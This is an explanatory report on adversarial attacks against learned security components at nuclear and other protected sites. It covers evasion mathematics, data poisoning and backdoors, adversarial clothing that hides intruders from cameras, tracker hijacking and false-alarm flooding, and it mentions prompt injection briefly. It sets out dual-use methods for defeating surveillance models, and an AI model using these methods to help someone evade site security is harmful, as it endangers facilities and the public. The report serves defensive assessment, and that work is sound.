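# Adversarial attacks on AI systems in security-critical organisations

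## How machine learning widens what an attacker can reach

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a machine-learning system that makes it err, fail or leak information. The attacker may tamper with the training data, the trained model, or the inputs it receives in use. In 2004 researchers demonstrated such attacks on simple statistical spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to attack neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image recognition. The literature has grown fast since. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this taxonomy of attacks in March 2025.

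Adversarial attacks matter particularly to nuclear plants, laboratories, military sites and utilities because some of them now use learned components for security. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote. Camera software trained to distinguish people from foxes and blowing branches is a learned component, unlike a door contact that closes a circuit.

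NIST's glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For a buried fence sensor, those points are the ground above it, the cable, the junction box and the alarm line. A machine learning component has equivalent points, but an attacker may also be able to tamper with it far from the site and years earlier, such as in the office where a contractor labelled the training pictures.

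Nuclear sites organise their defences as a physical protection system, which the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* describes as an integrated set of people, procedures and equipment that detects, delays and responds to intruders. Detection begins when a sensor goes off or a guard reports something odd, and it ends only when someone has judged the alarm genuine. The probability of detection is therefore the chance that the sensor reacts multiplied by the chance that the assessment is right. If a fence senses 90% of intrusions and the operators judge 90% of those alarms correctly, the site detects 81%. Walls, locks and barriers delay intruders, but the delay helps the guards only if it comes after the first detection, because they cannot respond to an intruder nobody has noticed.

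A facility's design basis threat is the official description of the attackers it must withstand. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* gives states a method for writing one. The American version is *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The July 2026 text describes well-trained attackers with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles, who may come by force, by stealth or by "deceptive actions", with help from a knowledgeable insider. It also lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and "a cyber attack", with no further detail. Machine learning does not appear in the text, and it is unclear whether wearing a pattern designed to confuse a camera would count as deception or as a cyber attack.

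### What learned components do at protected sites

Public accounts often fail to distinguish the AI that nuclear sites use from the AI that engineers would like them to use. The most careful inventory is *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, 2020), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, one of the US government's nuclear laboratories. Eggers and Sample described the use of AI in nuclear security as limited at the time, and for each application they listed what an attacker might gain by corrupting it. The grouping below follows theirs, though they wrote only that sites "may" use AI to monitor staff and equipment.

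| Area | In use or available by 2020 | Proposed or expected | What a successful attack could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | Anomaly detection in firewalls, antivirus and intrusion detection tools | Similar tools for operational technology, the computers that run physical processes | Let an intruder enter and stay unseen |
| Staff | Programs that flag unusual file use, logins or building entries | | Make an insider's behaviour pass as normal |
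| Entry and perimeter | Facial recognition, detection of abnormal behaviour | Voice recognition, fusion of video, microwave and infrared sensors, patrol robots, counter-drone systems | Hide an intruder, bury the real alarm under false ones, or get a stranger accepted as an employee |
| Equipment | Condition monitoring that predicts failures | Automatic execution of procedures, autonomous control of small reactors | Cause unexpected failures or plant actions in the wrong order |
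| Nuclear material | | Models that combine readings from scales, flowmeters and radiation monitors | Conceal a loss of material |
| Planning and response | | Models of a site's weak points, coordination of responders | Weaken the defences or misdirect the guards |

Five years later, the nuclear sector's use of AI had changed, though not by much. In *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies*, Case Lackner and Zarka (2026) drew on a workshop of 20 technical experts held within Vienna's nuclear policy community in October 2025. They list anomaly detection, intrusion detection and automated assessment of alerts as current uses. They label video analytics, identity verification and tamper detection "current and emerging", so the status of each is unclear. They attribute the sector's slow adoption to the age of its plants, which averaged 32 years in 2025, to regulators'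 examination of every change, and to long development times. A reactor can enter service three decades after its design began, as the fourth unit at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates did in 2024.

There are few named installations. By its own account, the video analytics vendor DAVANTIS counts the Ascó nuclear plant in Spain among its customers. The American Nuclear Society's *Seconds Matter* (2025), written from a supplier's perspective, presents machine-learning video analytics as a way to filter out nuisance alarms, which are set off by weather, animals and other harmless events. In the United States, Sandia National Laboratories has worked on an approach called Deliberate Motion Analytics. *Perimeter Intrusion Detection, Beyond the Fence, and Drone Detection, Using AI* (Russell, 2026) places it in a research programme on security for small reactors, so for now it counts as proposed.

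### One camera, from first footage to retraining

Consider a camera that watches a fence line and raises an alarm when its software classifies a moving shape as a person.

To train the model, the supplier gathers footage of fences in different seasons, adds pictures of people from other collections, and pays someone to label which frames contain a person. An attacker can poison this data by adding pictures, altering them or changing the labels, and so influence everything that follows. The data are a weakness even without an attacker. Developers assume, as Eggers and Sample point out, that the training data contain every kind of scene the model will encounter, but footage of real intruders crossing a nuclear fence is hard to come by.

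During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs match the labels in the training data. Few developers write all the training software themselves. Most use libraries from public repositories, and they often start from a model that someone else has trained. An attacker who alters a library or the starting model can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

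The finished model is a file that passes from the supplier to an installer and then to the site, perhaps on a maintenance laptop. An attacker who can swap the file controls every later output, and one who can only copy it can still study it away from the site.

Once the camera is running, a person outside the fence can change the pixel values the model receives by choosing what to wear, what to carry and how to move. They may also be able to see whether a patrol turns up, which reveals something about the model's output. Inside the site, an attacker could also target parts that any alarm system has, such as the alarm threshold and the link to the alarm station.

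When the seasons change or a new shed goes up, nuisance alarms increase, and the supplier retrains the model on recent footage. The operators' verdicts on past alarms are a natural source of labels. Because operation now feeds back into data collection, someone who could previously affect only what the camera saw on a given night has some influence, however slight, on what the next version learns. Eggers and Sample warn that corrupt operating data can skew results over time, and that a training set that keeps changing has different weaknesses from a fixed one.

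### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. For predictive systems, which classify or forecast, they recognise three goals. An integrity violation makes the model produce the wrong output, as when a security camera classifies an intruder as an animal. An availability breakdown makes the system too slow or unreliable to use when people need it. A privacy compromise extracts information about the model or its training data, which for the camera may include pictures of the site. For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets round the developer's restrictions on the model.

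Access comes in six kinds, and each corresponds to a point in the camera's life.

| What the attacker controls | Where it arises for the camera | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Collection and retraining | Poisoning |
| Labels on the training data | Marking of frames, verdicts on past alarms | Easier poisoning; without this control the attacker must use pictures with correct labels |
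| Source code | Training software and its libraries | Backdoors |
| The model | Delivery and updates | Direct changes to the weights |
| Inputs in service | The scene in front of the lens | Evasion, or setting off a backdoor |
| Queries | Watching the site's reactions, or testing a bought copy | Black-box evasion and most privacy attacks |

Older schemes use some of the same words differently. *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, Wendt's 2022 position paper from Sandia, divides the field into evasion, subversion, theft and misuse. The first three correspond roughly to evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. But Wendt uses "misuse" to mean the use of harmless AI for harmful purposes, especially faked video, which can threaten a site even if the site uses no AI.

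The taxonomy also deliberately excludes ordinary hacking of the computers on which a model runs. For example, it does not cover a burglar who defeats the learned component by breaking into the alarm server and switching the camera off. A security assessment therefore needs the older catalogues as well.

### Evasion as a search

Evasion means altering what a trained model receives so that it gives a wrong output. Put formally, it is a search problem. Let x be the input, such as the pixel values of one frame, y the correct answer, f the model, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct answer. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves:

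maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The condition on the right limits the attacker to changes no larger than ε. Researchers measure that size in several ways, such as the number of pixels altered or the largest change to any one pixel. Outdoors, the limit depends more on what a person can plausibly wear or carry, and the altered input must keep working as distance, angle and light vary. The attacker uses the same method as training, but adjusts the input to raise the loss while keeping the weights fixed, instead of adjusting the weights to lower the loss while keeping the inputs fixed.

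A linear classifier, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results, is a simple example. Suppose the camera's software reduces a moving shape to four measurements between 0 and 1: upright outline 0.6, blur 0.3, walking rhythm 0.5 and resemblance to an animal 0.4. Their weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2, in that order. The software subtracts 1.2 from the total and sounds the alarm if the result is above zero.

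score = 2(0.6) − 1(0.3) + 3(0.5) − 2(0.4) − 1.2 = 0.4

The alarm sounds. An attacker who can change each measurement by at most 0.1 does best by lowering the measurements with positive weights and raising those with negative weights, which gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5.

score = 2(0.5) − 1(0.4) + 3(0.4) − 2(0.5) − 1.2 = −0.4

The alarm stays silent because the score has dropped by 0.8, which is 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values (2 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 8). No other change within the limit lowers the score further. Under the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−score), the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.91. A change of slightly more than 0.05 per measurement would have been enough to silence the alarm.

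Real images are much easier to attack because they have many pixels, and tiny changes to each one add up. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the score by only about 0.01. A model can therefore handle rain, snow and electrical noise well in acceptance tests and still fail against a deliberate attack.

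Neural networks are not linear, but near any given input their gradient, or slope, plays the same role as the weights in a linear model. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction that most increases the model's error, as estimated from the gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the result back within the limit on the total change. Eggers and Sample reproduce a published case in which changing every pixel by 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, made an image recognition program misclassify a picture.

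All this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model fully and can therefore compute the gradient. Few real attackers know that much, but Vassilev and colleagues say the case is worth studying because it tests a system against the worst adversary, including one who knows about the defence and designs an adaptive attack to overcome it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, either as confidence scores or as bare decisions. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is still a lot at a guarded fence, where each query requires an approach that somebody may notice, but an attacker who has bought the same camera can query it without that risk. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

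An attacker who cannot make enough queries can instead train a substitute model for the same task, work out a white-box attack on it, and use the result on the real target. The four-measurement camera shows why this method, called transfer, can succeed. Suppose the attacker's substitute has weights of 1.5, −0.5, 2.5 and −2.5 and a constant of −0.6. It also gives the original shape a score of 0.4, and the same altered measurements lower its score to −0.3. The two models' weights have different values but the same signs, because both models had to learn what a walking person looks like. Researchers have observed something similar in neural networks, which tend to draw intersecting boundaries between classes when trained for the same task. Transfer is not certain to work, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, it depends on the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

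Attackers in the field have often used methods that need much less mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The pages' creators had cropped, masked or blurred images, which doesn't require computing a gradient.

### Routes into an isolated facility

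Eggers and Sample name five routes by which cyber attacks reach nuclear facilities and conclude that AI systems are potentially open to all five.

- Wired: a network with poor separation from the internet lets an outsider work inwards.
- Wireless: a radio link, or a wireless feature that someone left switched on in a device, does the same without a cable.
- Portable media: USB drives and maintenance laptops carry files to equipment that has no outside connection.
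- Insiders: employees and contractors can compromise a system on purpose or by mistake.
- Supply chain: someone corrupts or steals software or design information before the product arrives.

The usual remedies for these routes are separate networks, disabled radios, blocked ports, staff checks, and security terms in purchasing contracts. Case Lackner and Zarka see several of these becoming harder to apply. They expect some facilities to go from hundreds of connected devices to thousands or tens of thousands. Replacement parts for ageing equipment increasingly come with networking built in, which manufacturers do not always disclose and operators cannot always turn off. Some plants also take so long to build that a supplier may have gone out of business by the time they open.

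Many nuclear operators guard against the wired and wireless routes by isolating the plant's network, sometimes with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. This is a strong measure against conventional intrusion but does little against evasion, because sensors still pass information from outside to the model. A camera facing the fence line, for example, converts light into data and sends it to a model on the protected side of the boundary. An attacker who manipulates the scene sends no network traffic and plants no malicious file, so a firewall or virus scanner has nothing to detect. Microphones, vibration monitors and radiation detectors can be exploited in the same way, as can a scanner that feeds letters to a language model. A letter can contain text that the model follows as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

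By changing the scene in front of a camera, an attacker can push the model towards one of the outputs it already produces, alarm or no alarm, but cannot ordinarily run a program, read a file or move to another machine. The attacker also gets poor feedback unless they can watch how the guards react.

In the Idaho report, Eggers and Sample count any malicious compromise of the data used to run a model as a cyber attack. That would cover a doctored scene, but none of their five routes describes a stranger standing in front of a camera. An assessor who uses only the list of routes could miss that case.

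### Whether the surface really grows

Adding a component increases a system's attack surface by definition, but that does not show that the site has become easier to enter. Conventional sensors also have weaknesses. According to the IAEA, no sensor is fully effective, and every sensor is described by three characteristics: its probability of sensing, its rate of unwanted alarms and its potential for defeat. Seismic sensors lose sensitivity in frozen ground, and uneven terrain leaves gaps in a line-of-sight beam. Reducing a sensor's sensitivity to limit nuisance alarms makes it more likely to miss a person, and requiring two sensors to react before an alarm sounds also lowers the chance of sensing.

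A learned filter may improve a site's detection of intruders. In an invented example, a fence senses 95% of intrusions, and operators tired by nuisance alarms judge 80% of the real ones correctly, so the site detects 76%. The site then adds a model that passes on 98% of real intrusions and removes most nuisance alarms. If the operators, now less tired, judge 95% correctly, detection rises to 88%. But if an attacker has found a disguise that the model passes on only half the time, detection of that attacker falls to 45%. Any attack that pushes the model's pass rate below about 84% leaves the site worse off than it was with no model. The same filter can therefore make a site safer against most intruders but weaker against the few who prepare for it, and those are the attackers a design basis threat describes.

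The risk depends on where the model sits in the alarm system. A model that can only add alarms cannot suppress those from older sensors, although an attacker might still use it to overwhelm operators with false ones. A model that screens alarms before anyone sees them can suppress many of them. The proposed fusion systems therefore need particular care. The IAEA advises sites to mix sensor types so that no single method defeats them all, and a model that combines every feed into one output could undo part of that benefit. Some studies find that models which combine several kinds of data resist attack better, but others have attacked all the kinds at once.

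Eggers and Sample observed that the designers of most AI-based cyber defences had not considered attacks on the defences themselves, so a product bought to reduce the attack surface may enlarge it. They also judged that attacks on AI were, at the time, less likely than simpler attacks.

Machine learning does seem to introduce a new kind of weakness. An engineer who installs a microwave sensor can work out its blind spots from its physics. Nobody specifies a learned component's behaviour in advance. It comes from patterns in the training data, and Case Lackner and Zarka note that methods for verifying such systems in nuclear use are still developing. An attacker can look for failures in scenes that operators did not think to test.

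Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software, where a programmer who finds a faulty line can often correct it and leave the rest alone. A model has no such line to correct, and in the four-measurement example, reducing the weight on walking rhythm changes the score of every walking person the camera sees. The most widely used remedy, adversarial training, adds attacked examples with correct labels to the training data. It is expensive and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Other remedies have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed 10 methods for detecting attacked inputs and another that defeated 13 published defences. Wendt had already complained in 2022 that new attacks quickly overcame most defences, but expected defenders to eventually assemble a useful set of tools, as they had against spam.

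Finally, identical copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same flaws. A buried cable, by contrast, behaves differently in each site's soil, and the IAEA says that a protection system designed for one facility is unlikely to be optimal for another. This variety makes design harder, but it also means that an attacker has to study each site. Researchers have found universal perturbations, single changes that cause errors on most images and often work on differently built models too. Others found a universal way past the security company Cylance's malware detector. Neither result comes from security cameras at several plants, where lighting, mounting and local tuning would differ, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Conventional products can share a design fault too. Still, an attacker who buys one camera and works on it in private may learn something about every site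 that runs the same model, and the alarm logs at those sites would not record that work.

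## Deceiving cameras and perimeter sensors

A person detector is a model that finds people in an image and draws a box around each one. It first proposes many candidate boxes and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, which researchers often set at 0.5, merges those that overlap, and passes the rest to the alarm logic. An intruder whose best box scores 0.85 is detected, but if patterned clothing lowers the score of every box on that intruder below 0.5, nothing reaches the alarm logic, even though the person is plainly visible on the operator's screen.

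Researchers call such a pattern an adversarial patch if it covers a limited area, and adversarial clothing if it covers most of the body. Attackers could also alter the pixels directly, but they would have to hack into the camera first, according to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026). Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé published the first printable patch against person detectors in 2019. Later researchers put the patterns on T-shirts, then developed cloth with a repeating design that works from every side, and then designs that look like ordinary camouflage. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds such camouflage from small tiles and reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors.

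### Making a pattern survive outdoors

A pattern optimised for one photograph usually fails when the angle, light or distance changes. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. The attacker optimises the pattern over many randomly varied scenes instead of one. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, write the objective roughly as follows:

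minimise E[L(f(A(x, δ, t)), y)] + λ·TV(δ) over all patterns δ

Here x is a picture containing people, y is its correct labelling, and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of scale or dimmer light. A pastes the transformed pattern onto each person, and f is the detector. L measures how confidently the detector still finds people, so the attacker minimises it. In the general evasion formula, L was instead the model's error. E is the average over pictures and transformations. TV, or total variation, is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets the weight given to smoothness.

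*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that attackers often set L to the highest score of any box in the image, because the attack fails if even one box remains. It also explains several of the usual physical precautions. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, so attackers penalise unprintable ones. Fine detail blurs with distance and may be lost to the camera's noise reduction and compression, which is one reason to favour smooth patterns. Clothes also fold and sit differently on different bodies. When Zhang and colleagues shifted a pattern slightly in simulation, the attack weakened, so they added random shifts to the optimisation.

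These precautions recover only part of the loss. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *PBCAT* that physical attacks typically succeed less often than the same attacks in simulation. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes laboratory tests that display the patches on a flat screen, which makes the tests repeatable but leaves out the hardest part, the effects of ink and folds.

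Averaging scores across viewpoints can also favour a pattern that fails from one viewpoint over a pattern that works from all of them. Suppose one pattern produces scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 from four viewpoints, and another produces 0.4 from all four. The optimisation selects the first because its average is lower, at 0.3. But if the detection threshold is between 0.4 and 0.9, the detector finds the wearer of the first pattern from one viewpoint and the wearer of the second from none.

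### Missed frames and missed intruders

Someone who crosses a camera's view appears in many frames, and alarm software can require several detections before it acts. When it does, a momentary mistake, such as detecting a bush as a person in one frame, doesn't trigger the alarm. An attacker then has to keep the number of detections below the required number.

Suppose a camera analyses 20 frames while an intruder crosses the ground beside a fence. The alarm sounds if the software finds a person in at least three of them, and the intruder's patterned jacket causes a miss in 75% of frames. If the misses are independent, the alarm stays silent only when there are zero, one or two detections:

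P(silent) = 0.75²⁰ + 20(0.25)(0.75¹⁹) + 190(0.25²)(0.75¹⁸) = 0.003 + 0.021 + 0.067 ≈ 0.09

An intruder who is invisible in three frames out of four therefore still sets off the alarm 91% of the time.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because successive frames show nearly the same pose, angle and light. Suppose that misses come in blocks of five frames, and that the software misses the person throughout a block 75% of the time. The intruder has to get through four blocks, so the chance of raising no alarm is 0.75⁴, or 32%. In the extreme case, the jacket either works or fails for the whole crossing.

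| How the misses fall | Silent if the rule needs three detections | Silent if it needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9% | 0.3% |
| In blocks of five frames | 32% | 32% |
| All 20 frames or none | 75% | 75% |

The jacket has the same per-frame success rate in every row, so an assessor who knows only that rate can't tell which row applies. A more sensitive rule helps a great deal against scattered misses but does nothing against these long runs, and it causes more nuisance alarms.

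### AdvSerial

Huang, Ren and colleagues tried to produce those long runs in *AdvSerial* (July 2026). Their method targets cameras mounted high on poles and buildings, whereas most earlier patches were designed for street-level views. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025), Zhou, Chan and colleagues had already optimised shirts, trousers and hats over whole walking videos.

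AdvSerial optimises one pattern on photographs of pedestrians, computer-generated figures in random poses, and short sequences of a figure in motion. In the sequences, the penalty for a detection grows with the length of the run of misses it interrupts, which favours patterns that suppress detection steadily rather than intermittently. The method joins the pattern's repeated tiles along lines where the detector is least sensitive, leaving fewer visible seams for a patch-finding defence to detect.

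In simulation, the pattern hid people from YOLOv2, a detector from 2017, in 89.7% of images. The best earlier pattern did so in 69.1%, and a plain white patch in 17%. The pattern was much less effective on newer detectors it had not been designed for. YOLOv8n still detected 64% of the people, YOLOv10n 67%, and YOLOv12n, from 2025, 92%. The paper's figures for transfer to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different structure, are hard to reconcile. One comparison gives a 79% success rate for a pattern made on YOLOv2, while another gives 4% to 30% for patterns made on the YOLO family.

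The physical trials used printed garments and a Hikvision surveillance camera, mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. A version designed for YOLOv5n made that detector miss the wearer in 392 of 525 images, or about 75%, compared with about 90% in simulation. Its mean confidence fell from 84% to 39%. The result depended strongly on how the wearer moved. The detector found people in ordinary clothes in every posture, but with the pattern it found them in:

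- 8% of frames while they were sneaking
- 9% while standing
- 16% while running
- 29% while swinging their arms
- 36% while walking

If the alarm requires three detections in 20 frames and misses are independent, a walking intruder would escape detection about 1% of the time and a sneaking one about 81%. Correlated misses would change both figures, but posture, which an intruder can choose, clearly matters a lot.

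Huang and colleagues measured runs of consecutive missed frames in a simulated road intersection. On YOLOv2, the longest run in each video had a median of about 11 frames and a maximum of about 29. At 25 frames a second, the camera's speed in the physical trials, those runs would last about 0.4 and 1.2 seconds. Crossing a cleared strip beside a fence usually takes longer. Such runs would disrupt an alarm rule that needs continuous detection, but they don't show that anyone could cross a perimeter unnoticed.

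Lighting and weather also account for some of the reported success. In simulated scenes viewed from a steep angle, the detector missed people with one version of the pattern in 42% of sunny images and 79% of clear-night images. But it also missed people in ordinary clothes in 6% of the sunny images and 31% of the night ones, so the pattern added about 36 and 49 percentage points respectively.

The simulated success rate dropped to about 57% when the camera was almost directly overhead, where it captures little of the torso. Huang and colleagues advise operators to point cameras down at more than 45 degrees, but in their simulation the pattern worked almost perfectly up to 60 degrees. Their advice to cover the same ground with cameras from several directions seems better supported, because in the physical trials the patterns for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 barely worked from a few angles behind the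 wearer. All the tests used research detectors with known weights, so they provide little direct evidence about commercial alarm software.

### Attacks on tracking

Many surveillance systems add a tracker, which links each person's detections in successive frames into one path and gives that person an identity number. A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection, and it supports rules such as "alarm if someone walks towards the fence and stops". *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) argues that researchers should judge attacks on surveillance by their effect on tracking, since a person missed in one frame may reappear in the next with the same identity number.

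The simplest attack on a tracker deprives it of detections. AdvSerial lengthened the longest gap in tracking from 10 frames to 74 with DeepSORT and from 8 to 47 with ByteTrack, both of which depend on a separate detector. The gap stayed at 13 frames with QDTrack, which compares people's appearance across frames, and grew only from 6 to 8 with SiamRPN++, which searches each new frame for a stored image of its target. Trackers like SiamRPN++ need something else to pick out the target first, so they can help follow an intruder but can't replace the first detection.

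Other attacks leave the person detectable but disrupt the tracking of their movement. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes tracker hijacking, in which a patch shifts the detected box opposite to the person's real movement. The tracker then searches the wrong place, loses the person, and after some frames assigns a new identity. *PapMOT* (2025) presents printable patches that create new identities and break the link with the old ones. A switch of identity may not matter at a fence where any person should raise an alarm, but it matters more where the software has to tell whether someone has loitered, or whether the person who left a building is the one who entered it.

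### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras form an image from emitted heat, so ink that changes only a garment's visible colour has little effect on them. Attackers have instead used heated or insulating materials, which change the warm outline that a thermal detector is trained to recognise. Sites often pair visible and thermal cameras for night work, so an attacker has to deceive both.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, built a garment to deceive surveillance cameras. It looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer switches on a heater. Within 50 seconds, a printed pattern appears for visible-light cameras, and the warm areas form a second pattern for thermal ones. A guard who checks the shirt before then would see nothing unusual.

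Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in real surveillance settings, but they show example scenes from those trials rather than counts. In their digital tests against four detectors, the pattern succeeded 38% to 54% of the time on one set of visible images and 80% to 89% of the time on one set of thermal images. For YOLOv5, the rates were 50% and 89%. If those rates applied to the same intruder, and either camera could raise the alarm, the chance of deceiving both would be between 39% and 50%, depending on how much the failures overlapped. In the field examples, the clothing worked against both cameras up to 30 metres and within a viewing angle of 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, the visible pattern became too small and blurred, but the thermal one still worked.

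### Flooding operators with false alarms

An attacker can also make the detector find people who are not there. Zheng and colleagues call this an appearing attack, as opposed to a hiding attack. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that an appearing attack can flood a system with false detections and distract its operators.

The alarm rule that makes hiding harder also makes false alarms easier to trigger. If a pattern makes the detector see a false person in only 25% of frames, and errors are independent, it sets off the alarm 91% of the time under the same rule of three detections in 20 frames. The attacker needs only a few successes at any point to cause a false alarm, whereas hiding requires success almost throughout the crossing.

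The damage then depends on how operators handle the alarms. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to assess, two a minute occupy one operator completely. After hundreds of false alarms from one camera, operators may also start dismissing real ones, like the tired operators in the earlier fence example, or ask a technician to make the camera less sensitive.

Researchers seem to have studied causing false alarms far less than hiding, and the papers discussed here include no trial with working operators. Unlike hiding, a burst of alarms from one part of the fence alerts guards to that spot. An attacker may not need machine learning to cause false alarms, since throwing objects at a fence or shaking it can set off many conventional sensors.

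### Tests on commercial products

The largest test of these attacks on commercial products was on cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested the sign recognition in four popular car models. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide stop signs or speed limit signs, built them on two public detectors, and tried each combination three times. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked, and the other two worked every time, both against the same car's stop sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar AI models.

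One likely reason is that some cars remember signs, a function separate from the detector. Three of the four cars still remembered a sign a minute after the researchers had hidden it, even when they had seen it for only one second. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Memory helps attacks that use a false sign, because the car needs to see the sign only once.

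These results revived a debate about whether altered road signs can fool a moving car. In 2017 Jiajun Lu and colleagues tested altered stop signs and argued that a moving car would see a sign from so many distances and angles that it would classify most of the images correctly. Expectation over transformation answered part of that objection. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported consistent success against a commercial car in real driving, and described this as the first physical attack on a commercial classification system. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with both sides, because a product can be completely vulnerable to one attack, but success against one product does not reliably predict success against another.

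Much of this applies to a fixed security camera. Like the cars' memory, an alarm that stays on until an operator acknowledges it preserves a single detection, so an intruder must avoid detection for the whole crossing. The attacker usually doesn't know the camera's model either, and attacks developed on other models may transfer just as unreliably to an unfamiliar product.

Other differences favour the attacker. A fixed camera has a constant height, angle and background, so an intruder can prepare for one view. An intruder wearing the pattern can also choose the speed, posture, route and weather, whereas a sign has to work for every passing car. There seems to be no comparable public test of commercial perimeter software, so neither the 6.7% from cars nor the 75% from AdvSerial is a reliable estimate for a particular site.

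### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains the detector on attacked examples, has the best record among defences that change the detector. Earlier versions mostly trained on images with faint noise spread over the whole image. Li and colleagues combined that noise with small, strong patches on the objects, and used the detector's gradients to find the most vulnerable places to put the patches.

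They tested each defence against attacks designed with knowledge of it. The figures below give average precision for Faster R-CNN, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rises as the detector finds more people and falls as it draws more false boxes. The last three columns are for a printed patch, clothing with a repeating pattern, and camouflage clothing.

| Defence | Ordinary images | Patch | Patterned clothing | Camouflage clothing |
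|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| NAPGuard, which looks for patches | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Jedi, which looks for unusually complex areas | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Earlier adversarial training | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The new method lowers the score on ordinary images by less than one point. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 for the earlier method, and the finished detector should run no slower than before. The protection is still partial and varies between detectors. On DN-DETR, a more recent design, the score against patterned clothing was only 16.8. Li and colleagues did not train any of the popular YOLO detectors, because their method starts from a network that has already had adversarial training, and no such network was available for YOLO.

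Zhang and colleagues show that an attack can succeed far more often when the attacker knows about the defence. They tested an earlier adversarially trained detector with two people who turned in circles 4 metres from the camera. Clothes designed for an undefended detector fooled it in 5% of images, compared with 77% for clothes designed for the trained detector itself. They then used three AI models together to design one shirt and one pair of trousers. That outfit defeated nine defences, with success rates from 65% to 98%.

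Li and colleagues ran most of their tests in simulation, which they argue is sufficient because physical attacks are usually weaker. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this argument. Of the nine defences tested against their outfit, Jedi was the strongest in simulation but only the fifth strongest in the physical test, where it failed in 88% of images.

### Finding and masking patches

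Patch detection uses a second program to find suspicious areas of an image and remove them before the image reaches the detector, without changing the detector itself. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 patch defences on 94 kinds of patch and 94,000 images. Across all the detectors, average precision was 31 with no defence and about 76 with each of the three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a live alarm, and in physical tests it sometimes misidentified people as patches and removed them from the image.

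Those averages come from attacks designed without accounting for the defence. Attacks designed with knowledge of it easily evaded several of the programs, though PAD resisted them comparatively well. The programs also had more trouble detecting natural-looking patches, apparently because their training had included too few. Retraining one program on the larger collection raised its score against an unfamiliar pattern from 4 to 71.

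Large patterns are a more basic problem. Zhang and colleagues found that one defence worked against a patch of the usual size but gave no benefit when an informed attacker made the patch's sides 50% longer. If a pattern covers most of the body, a program that removes it also removes most of the person from the image. A site could instead raise an alarm when it suspects a pattern, since few innocent visitors would wear one at a fence. But the program would have to recognise the pattern first, and NAPGuard flagged AdvSerial's clothing in only one of 525 images.

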